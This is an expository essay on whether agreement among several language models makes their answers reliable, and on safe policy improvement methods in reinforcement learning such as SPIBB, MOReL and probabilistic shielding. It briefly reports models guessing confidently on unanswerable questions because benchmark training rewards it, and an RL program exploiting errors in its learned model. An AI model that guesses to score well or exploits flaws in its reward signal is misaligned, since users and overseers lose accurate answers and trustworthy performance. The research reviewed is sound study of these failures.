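Models from different companies might share fewer errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a July preprint, tested this with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted each problem once without seeing the others' work, and a program compared their final answers. The table shows the panel's accuracy when it always gave its most common answer and when it answered only if all four models agreed.

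| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy, always answering | Share answered unanimously | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 73.4% | 53% | 92.5% |
| AIME-2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 70.0% | 33% | 100% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% |

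Unanimity improved accuracy on every benchmark, most impressively in mathematics. The perfect score on AIME-2024 covers only ten problems, and a panel with a true error rate of 26% would answer all ten correctly about one time in twenty. On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14% of the questions, so no rule based on agreement between these models could have caught those errors.

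Liu gives a formula for the chance of such an error:

s^M · ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When a model is wrong, s is the chance that it gives the wrong answer other models also tend to give. The formula assumes that problems vary in difficulty and that a hard problem is hard for every model. The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that, if they are, they all give the common wrong answer.

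Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time, and a wrong model gives one particular wrong answer with probability s = 0.5. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance that they all give that wrong answer is 0.01%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, these chances rise to 7% and 0.44%. If s is also raised to 0.9, the chance of a shared wrong answer is 4.6%. A designer who estimated the risk from accuracy alone could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

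The simple form of the formula predicted shared errors on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, nearly three times the actual figure, because it assumes each question has a single tempting wrong answer. Questions with ten options may have several, and a version that allows for this predicted 15.5%. Someone has to measure all the formula's inputs on questions with known answers, so a designer can't use it in a field where nobody has checked the models.

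### Checking the GPQA result

The preprint's only author is an independent researcher, and its GPQA results need particular caution. Accuracy of 37% is surprisingly low for these models, since guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score 25%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, answered about half of GPQA correctly.

The answer format may explain this. Liu states that the program graded GPQA by matching option letters, but the examples in the preprint's appendix are numbers and phrases, so the models apparently answered in their own words. If so, the program could mark a right answer wrong because of its wording, or count two equivalent answers as a disagreement.

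Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, and found that two of the answers were right. In one, the models wrote "1, 2, and 4" where the answer key had "1, 2, 4". Marking both as right raises the accuracy of the unanimous answers from 20 out of 26 to 22 out of 26, or 85%. In a third case, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram. Seeing the four answer options would probably have made the expected unit clear.

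The remaining three look like real shared errors. On one physics question, all the models made the same assumption about how a particle accelerates and calculated 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key had 3,536. The GPQA figures therefore show that such models sometimes share mistakes in science, but they are weak evidence of how often.

### How often models make the same mistake

Larger studies confirm that models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a task of rating job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

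Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A designer who fills a plausible set with the best available models may therefore get less protection from each extra model than she would with weaker ones.

Liu is more optimistic about diversity, with some reason. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of different sizes from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Using different families helps, but the errors are still far from independent. How often models give the same wrong answer also depends on the type of question. Models that err in mathematics usually give different answers because there are countless wrong ones, while a multiple-choice test has only a few to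 choose from.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)φ],

where n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, was contradicted by it or neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

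When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of the errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent models. The correlation was again higher among the most accurate models.

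Asking one model the same question many times is worse still. Ding used data from 53 people who had each asked models questions 50 times. On GPQA, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Shared errors hurt majority voting more than they hurt a rule that lets any one model veto an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so a panel that answered only when all fifteen agreed could have been wrong on at most 1.6% of the questions, compared with 15.7% for the majority. This is good evidence for keeping the veto, although the unanimous panel might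 have answered far fewer questions.

### Language models that should say "I don't know"

A single model could also abstain, which would take less computation than running a panel. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining.

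Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained by 24% on average. Some models' reasoning included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. A carefully written instruction helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues don't think it solves the underlying problem. They used another language model to identify abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

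The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but a newer test with robots found the same pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions, each with an image. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Among the GPT 5.4 models, those that reasoned for longer declined less often.

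Training is a likely reason that models guess instead of abstaining. Developers mainly train models to score well on benchmarks, as *Twin Worlds* (2026) points out, and a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" makes guessing worthwhile. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a method that gives a reward of between 0.2 and 0.8 for abstaining. If a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model that gets 0.6 for abstaining does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%.

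These results favour a separate check for disagreement over relying on each model to report its own uncertainty. But the check can fail on unanswerable questions too. If four models all assumed that the dog weighed 20 kilograms, they would agree on a dose of 100 milligrams, and the panel would give that answer without indicating any uncertainty.

### Abstaining still has consequences for an agent

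An abstaining classifier passes the case to someone else, and benchmarks usually give it zero for that case or exclude the case from its accuracy. When its models disagree, a unanimity agent follows its default instead, and the results count toward its performance.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices for a firm. Its models agree on 850 of them and are right about 99.5% of those, as the jury was on MATH-500. The agent leaves the other 150 unpaid by default. If 75 of these were due, the firm has 75 late payments and about four other mistakes. The agent's benchmark accuracy would be 99.5%, but the firm would find something wrong with 8% of its invoices. If the default were to pay, the firm would instead have paid 75 invoices that it shouldn't have, and it might not get the money back.

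A fixed reward for abstaining doesn't reflect the harm done by taking the default action, which varies from case to case, whether the models disagree by themselves or an attacker makes them. For example, paying the staff a week late does more harm than paying a stationery supplier a week late.

An agent may also learn less from abstaining than a classifier does. The limit of N − 1 abstentions holds only because the learner sees the right answer each time it abstains. An agent that asks a mentor by default may learn in the same way. An agent that learns nothing from its default, like the farm agent with its untried seed, may abstain without limit.

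### Agreeing on a label and agreeing on an act

Models can disagree about the facts and still agree on what to do. Suppose two models are used to assess a patient with an infection. One assigns a fairly high probability to bacterium A as the cause, and the other to bacterium B. The same antibiotic works against both, so each model assigns a value of 8 to giving it and 0 to waiting. A classifier that had to name the bacterium would abstain, but a unanimity agent whose default is to wait would give the antibiotic.

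The reverse also happens. Suppose two models classify a wild mushroom, and both say that it is edible, one with 99% confidence and the other with 90%. Eating it is worth 1 if it is edible and −50 if it is poisonous. The expected value is

0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 under the first model, and
0.9 − 5 = −4.1 under the second.

A classifier would report a unanimous answer, but a unanimity agent whose default is to leave the mushroom alone would not eat it.

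Sometimes the right action is clear even when no label is defensible. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) considers 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the outcome that a classifier is meant to predict. Any single label for the group would be wrong for half of it, so the paper's classifier abstains despite plentiful evidence. Suppose the outcome is repaying a loan, and a lender gains 30 on each repaid loan and loses 10 on each default. If every plausible model puts the chance of repayment close to one half, each loan has an expected profit of about 10 under all of them, so a unanimity agent would lend.

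The jury's rate of agreement is a poor guide to how often a unanimity agent would act. On an open-ended problem, the jury's four models have to find the same answer among many possible ones. For a unanimity agent to act, its models only have to agree that one option is better than the default, which may be much easier. But where a rare outcome would be very harmful, models that give the same answer may still disagree about whether to act, because one may put the risk at 1% and another at 10%, and their final answers don't show this difference. Consensus sampling does use the models' probabilities, but these are probabilities of producing an output, which needn't match the probability that something will go wrong.

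Models may also agree on an act for different reasons, which later lead them to disagree. Black and colleagues found that networks of similar accuracy on a credit dataset shared, on average, fewer than two of the five features that most influenced their decisions. In the infection case, suppose that bacterium A needs three days of treatment and bacterium B needs ten. Both models agree on the first dose, but on the fourth day they disagree about whether to continue, so the agent's default determines whether the patient gets the rest of the course.

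## Comparison with safe policy improvement in reinforcement learning

When a classifier abstains, someone else has to decide what happens next. Safe policy improvement is closer to the unanimity agent's problem, because its default is a way of acting. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. An organisation already runs a baseline policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A program studies a fixed batch of records from running that policy and proposes a new one without trying out any actions. The organisation should switch only if the new policy is very likely to be at least as good.

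This problem, called safe policy improvement, matters most where mistakes are slow to show. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, mention crop management and clinical tests, where results can take years and a bad update could do harm the whole time. The usual requirement is

Pr[ρ(new) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The organisation chooses ζ, the loss it will tolerate, and δ, the chance it will accept of losing more than that.

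### Maximising the smallest gain

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, propose the policy π that solves

maximise, over π, the minimum of ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) for ξ in Ξ.

Here π_B is the baseline policy and Ξ is the plausible set. Each model ξ in Ξ gives the chance of every possible next state after every action. For each policy, the method finds the smallest gain over the baseline across the models in Ξ, then picks the policy whose smallest gain is largest.

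The baseline gains 0 over itself, so the largest worst-case gain is never negative. If it is positive, the chosen policy has a higher expected value than the baseline under every model, so it dominates the baseline. If it is 0, no policy dominates the baseline, and a unanimity agent would keep it. The objective therefore applies the unanimity rule with the baseline as default, and also selects among improvements. It never picks a dominated policy, because a policy that was better under every model would have a larger worst-case gain.

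For the farm agent with fallow as its default, planting with cover gains at least 0.9 and millet gains at least 2.3, so this rule picks millet. If the default is early planting, cover gains at least 0.8 and millet can lose 1.4, so the rule picks cover. A maxmin agent would sow millet in both cases.

Sometimes only a randomized policy improves on the baseline under every model. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline is worth 2 under one model and 1 under another. One alternative is worth 3 and 1, and a second is worth 2 and 2, so each only ties with the baseline under one of the models. Choosing between the two alternatives with a coin flip is worth 2.5 and 1.5 on average, a gain of 0.5 under both models. A unanimity agent that considered only deterministic policies would keep the baseline.

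### Building the set and solving the problem

The plausible set comes from the records. For each state and action, the program estimates the probabilities of the next states. It then keeps every model whose probabilities differ from these estimates by a total of at most

e = √[(2/N) · log(S · A · 2^S / δ)],

where N is the number of times the records show that action in that state, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The set contains the true model with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

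This takes a lot of data. With 25 states, four actions and a δ of 5%, a hundred observations of an action in a given state give an e of about 0.71, when the largest possible difference is 2. Reducing e to 0.1 takes about 5,000 observations. With twelve or fewer, e is above 2, so the set allows any probabilities.

Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest gain of one proposed policy over the baseline is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because the same model determines the value of both policies. A change that lowers the new policy's value may lower the baseline's too, so the program can't look for the worst case of each separately.

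The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same value under every model, so maximising the smallest gain is the same as maxmin. Petrik and colleagues build an approximate method by assuming these effects are known even when they aren't. The assumption is often nearly right, because the records usually come from running the baseline. But it shrinks the set of models, and if the smaller set leaves out the true model, the guarantee no longer holds. Laroche and colleagues add that if the baseline takes every available action at least some of the time, the method treats all its estimates as exact.

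Petrik and colleagues tried the approximation on a grid that represents customers using a website. With few samples, it improved on the baseline, while a policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could do much worse than the baseline. They also tested it on buying and selling energy with a battery. The battery's physics was known, so the program only had to learn how prices moved between ten levels, rather than the outcomes of about 1,000 combinations of state and action. The approximation did best in most cases, though these results average only five runs.

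### Comparing ranges instead of models

Suppose there are two models, and the baseline is worth 2 under the first and 6 under the second. The table shows which new policies each of three tests would accept.

| Value of new policy under the two models | Better than the baseline under each model? | Maxmin: better worst case? | Worst case better than the baseline's best case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
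| 5 and 5 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 7 and 7 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The policy in the first row gains 1 over the baseline whichever model is true. The last test rejects it because its worst case, 3, is below the baseline's best case, 6. That comparison takes one value from the first model and the other from the second, although only one of the models can be true. An exact copy of the baseline would also fail this test.

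Petrik and colleagues attribute this test to the standard statistical approach. In their example, the baseline is worth 10 or −10, depending on the model, and the best policy is worth 11 or −9. The test compares the best policy's lowest value, −9, with the baseline's highest, 10, and keeps the baseline, even though the best policy is worth 1 more under each model. The loss from using the test instead of comparing the two policies model by model can be arbitrarily large.

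Decision theorists call the same test a twofold preference. Echenique and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Henry Kyburg in 1983. They use it to describe people who know the range of results each option can have but can't work out how those results depend on the state of the world. Such people may turn down an option that is better in every state, as experiments on auctions and voting have found. In Echenique and colleagues' version, a default is harder to replace the more its value varies. Their version also allows a separate set of models for each side of the comparison, so a cautious doctor could use a wider set to judge a new treatment than to judge the existing one.

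If a computer can run both policies under the same model, there is no need to require the new policy's worst case to beat the baseline's best case. But a designer may have only two separate reports, one with a range of 2 to 6 for the baseline and the other with a range of 3 to 7 for the new policy. If she doesn't know which values come from the same model, she can rule out a loss only by imposing that requirement.

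### High-confidence policy improvement

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced a method in 2015 that needs no model of the world. It uses the records to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's value. The organisation adopts the policy only if this bound is high enough compared with the baseline, and otherwise keeps the baseline everywhere.

The bound relies on importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the baseline. For example, suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy always takes the first. In runs of ten steps, the baseline takes the first action every time in only one run in 1,024 on average. Such a run gets a weight of 1,024, and all other runs get a weight of zero.

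With thirty steps, fewer than one run in a billion would match. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data these methods need grow exponentially with the length of the task. The methods are better suited to single decisions, such as which search results to show, because the ratios don't multiply from step to step. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses such bounds to decide when to deploy a new policy for these decisions.

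*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses learned models for the same aim. Its method draws many samples from the records, learns a model of the world from each, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to find an approximate lower bound. A bound with 95% confidence ignores roughly the lowest 5% of the estimates, so the method is closer to requiring agreement from most of the models than from all of them. If one model in fifty predicts a disaster, the bound may not reflect it.

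### SPIBB: a default for each state and action

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, decides separately for each action in each state whether to fall back on the baseline policy. It counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

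Suppose the farm has 300 records of one kind of field, the threshold is 10, and the three seasons with a new seed happened to go very well.

| Action | Baseline probability | Records | Estimated value | Policy that trusts the estimates | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant early | 0.20 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant with cover | 0.30 | 90 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sow millet | 0.49 | 147 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.99 |
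| Sow new seed | 0.01 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |

A policy that relies on the estimates sows only the new seed, based on three seasons of evidence. SPIBB sows it exactly as often as the baseline does and otherwise improves on the baseline where the evidence is good. Because the baseline occasionally tries the seed, records of it keep accumulating, whereas a unanimity agent whose default is always to leave the field fallow collects none. But if the baseline sows the seed one season in a hundred, collecting ten records takes about 1,000 seasons.

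If the three seasons had gone badly, SPIBB would still sow the seed 1% of the time. Laroche and colleagues describe a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it, so it would stop sowing the seed. The variant loses the theoretical guarantee but was usually safer and better in their experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict cut-off with a softer limit on changes, and reports improvements in safety and average performance when the threshold is 10.

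SPIBB aims to find a policy that does best under the estimated model among those that lose no more than ζ against the baseline under any plausible model. This is a form of unanimity that tolerates small losses. Copying the baseline is a quick way to meet the condition, though it doesn't always give the best policy. The small losses can add up if each new policy becomes the next baseline.

### SPIBB's guarantee and its results

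Laroche and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the loss is no greater than

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] · √[(2/n) · log(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)] − (estimated gain),

where V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor and n is the threshold. Their main test world is a grid of 25 squares with four actions and a γ of 0.95. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner, so no total can exceed 1. With a threshold of 10 and a δ of 5%, the formula allows a loss of about 180. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1, leaving aside the estimated gain, would take a threshold of about 33 million.

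Later work has improved the formula, but not enough to change this. The best bound known to Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, still allows a loss of about 73 in the same world. They note that researchers usually set the threshold by hand instead of using the value the theory requires. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at hand-set thresholds therefore comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

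Laroche and colleagues repeated each test on small problems 100,000 times, with new records each time, and looked at the worst 1% of runs as well as the average. In the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. A program that relied on its estimates improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned a catastrophic policy, even with large datasets, because the baseline tried some actions so rarely that they appeared in the records only once or twice. SPIBB's variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs.

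A maxmin program did even worse than the one that treated its estimates as exact. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, regardless of the goal. Maxmin can rank a policy with a low but well-known value above one with a higher but uncertain value, even if the baseline is already subject to that uncertainty. The program is meant to include a safety test that keeps the baseline if the new policy fails. The new policies always failed this test in these experiments, so the poor results come from policies it would have rejected.

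In randomly generated worlds with a poor baseline, trusting the estimates was better and safer than SPIBB when data were scarce, because almost any change was an improvement. But with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. The helicopter is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so they counted similar states instead of identical ones. Over 300 runs, an ordinary network did worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. The SPIBB version's average score beat the baseline at any threshold of 1 or more, and its score in the worst 10% of runs did so at thresholds of 8 or more.

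### MOReL: stopping where the models disagree

A count of similar states is a rough measure of ignorance. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement between models instead. It trains four neural networks on the same records, with different initial weights, to predict the next state. The disagreement about an action is the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, MOReL labels the action "unknown" in that state.

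The program then trains a policy in a simulation built from the learned model. Whenever the policy takes an unknown action, the simulation moves permanently to a halt state that gives a low reward at every step, so the policy learns to avoid such actions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the known region as the cases where all models that fit the data nearly agree, which is even closer to the idea of a plausible set.

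One outlying network is enough to label an action unknown. This works somewhat like a veto, but a high enough expected reward can outweigh it. Suppose a cautious plan is worth 80, and a bolder one has a 95% chance of yielding 100 and a 5% chance of reaching the halt state, worth −100. The program chooses the bolder plan because its expected value is 90.

Another difference is that MOReL checks whether its networks agree on where an action will lead, while a unanimity agent checks whether its models agree that the action is better than the default. If two networks predict that a robot will land on different but equally safe squares, MOReL penalises the move, but a unanimity agent may make it. MOReL's halt state also exists only in training, so a deployed robot that reaches an unfamiliar state will keep following its policy unless the designer adds a stopping mechanism.

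Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, with five datasets of about a million steps for each robot. MOReL got the best result in 12 of the 20 cases, against 5 for the best earlier method. On a second benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 and the next best method averaged 54.9. All the scores for rival methods came from other papers. Without the halt state, the same kind of program did well at first but often got worse as training continued, probably because it was exploiting errors in its model.

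Like SPIBB, MOReL depends on the policy that produced its data. On a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movements. With enough data, MOReL is very likely to do at least nearly as well as the policy that produced it. However, MOReL doesn't use that policy as a default to return to when the networks disagree.

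### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly tried to reduce the amount of data needed and to extend the guarantees to larger problems. Engelen and colleagues use known connections between states. If the chance of slipping is the same on fifty squares and the records contain four attempts on each, their version of SPIBB treats these as 200 observations of one probability. They also remove actions that can't be best whatever the probabilities are, which requires no data. They report that these techniques reduce the data needed by several orders of magnitude with the same guarantee. But someone has to know which probabilities are equal, and a wrong assumption could lead the program to treat an estimate as reliable for a square with very little data.

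SPIBB can also be only as safe as the baseline policy it falls back on. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a shield that blocks dangerous actions even when the baseline takes them. They use the records to estimate a range for every transition probability. They then calculate each action's worst-case chance of avoiding unsafe states until the agent reaches a target, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. In three of the four test problems, the shield allowed an action only if this chance was above 80%, and in the fourth only if it was above 99%.

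Across 1,000 runs of each experiment, shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. However, the baselines were partly random (95% random in one problem), so the shield had many unsafe actions to remove.

The shield can also make the agent stall. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, policies trained on small datasets learned to avoid the holes but didn't reach the goal. If no action meets the safety threshold, the program allows those that come closest, so it gives no protection in the most dangerous states. Someone must also specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

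Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) write that existing guarantees mostly cover small problems with fixed data. Their paper, *Deep SPI*, extends the theory to agents that keep learning from new experience with a neural model of the world. Each new policy has to stay close to the current one, which makes every update an improvement under the theory's conditions. They report results on 57 Atari games that match or exceed those of PPO, a widely used training method. The default is the agent's own latest policy, so it changes with every update, and nobody outside the training process approves it.

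Much of offline reinforcement learning is cautious but doesn't test each policy change against a set of plausible models. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes a common strategy of steering a policy towards actions that the data support, either by penalising departures from past behaviour or by lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. This works with large neural networks, but it doesn't give an operator a set of models that all favour the new policy. The methods with explicit guarantees are still easiest to apply where someone can list the states and count the records.

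### Which parts a unanimity agent can borrow

The most useful part of safe policy improvement is a default whose results have been measured. A designer who makes "leave the field fallow" or "stop the pump" the default has to argue that it is tolerable, whereas an organisation that has run its baseline for years has records of the results. It can check those results against a minimum standard before making the baseline a default, and choose something else if the baseline fails.

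Comparing whole policies also avoids missing some gains, because the test can accept two changes that are worth making only together, as it did for the farm agent's early planting and water contract. The data determine how wide the set of plausible models should be at a stated confidence level.

That confidence applies to a single update, so the more often an organisation updates its policy, the more likely at least one update is to break the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only average reward, so a new policy can pass despite a small chance of a very large loss. Accepting such a policy is right only if the reward reflects how bad the loss is and the models estimate its probability correctly.

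Petrik et al. and Kidambi et al. assume that the reward is known, or that a program can learn it from the records like everything else. This is reasonable for profit from a battery, but no number of records can show how much damage to a wetland should count against a harvest. A designer who is unsure about such values also has to test the new policy with every plausible reward function.

The records also have to come from a world like the one in which the new policy will run. The battery example assumes that the owner's trades don't affect prices. That may be true of one small battery, but if thousands of owners adopted the same improved policy, they would all buy and sell at the same moments and change the prices. Every model in the plausible set would make the same false assumption, so their agreement would not reveal the problem.

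An agent may have no baseline for an unfamiliar task. A firm can compare a new way of handling invoices with several years of the old one. But if the firm asks an agent to negotiate its first purchase of a factory, it has no records from which to measure a default or estimate how the other side will respond, so the designer must again choose both by judgment.
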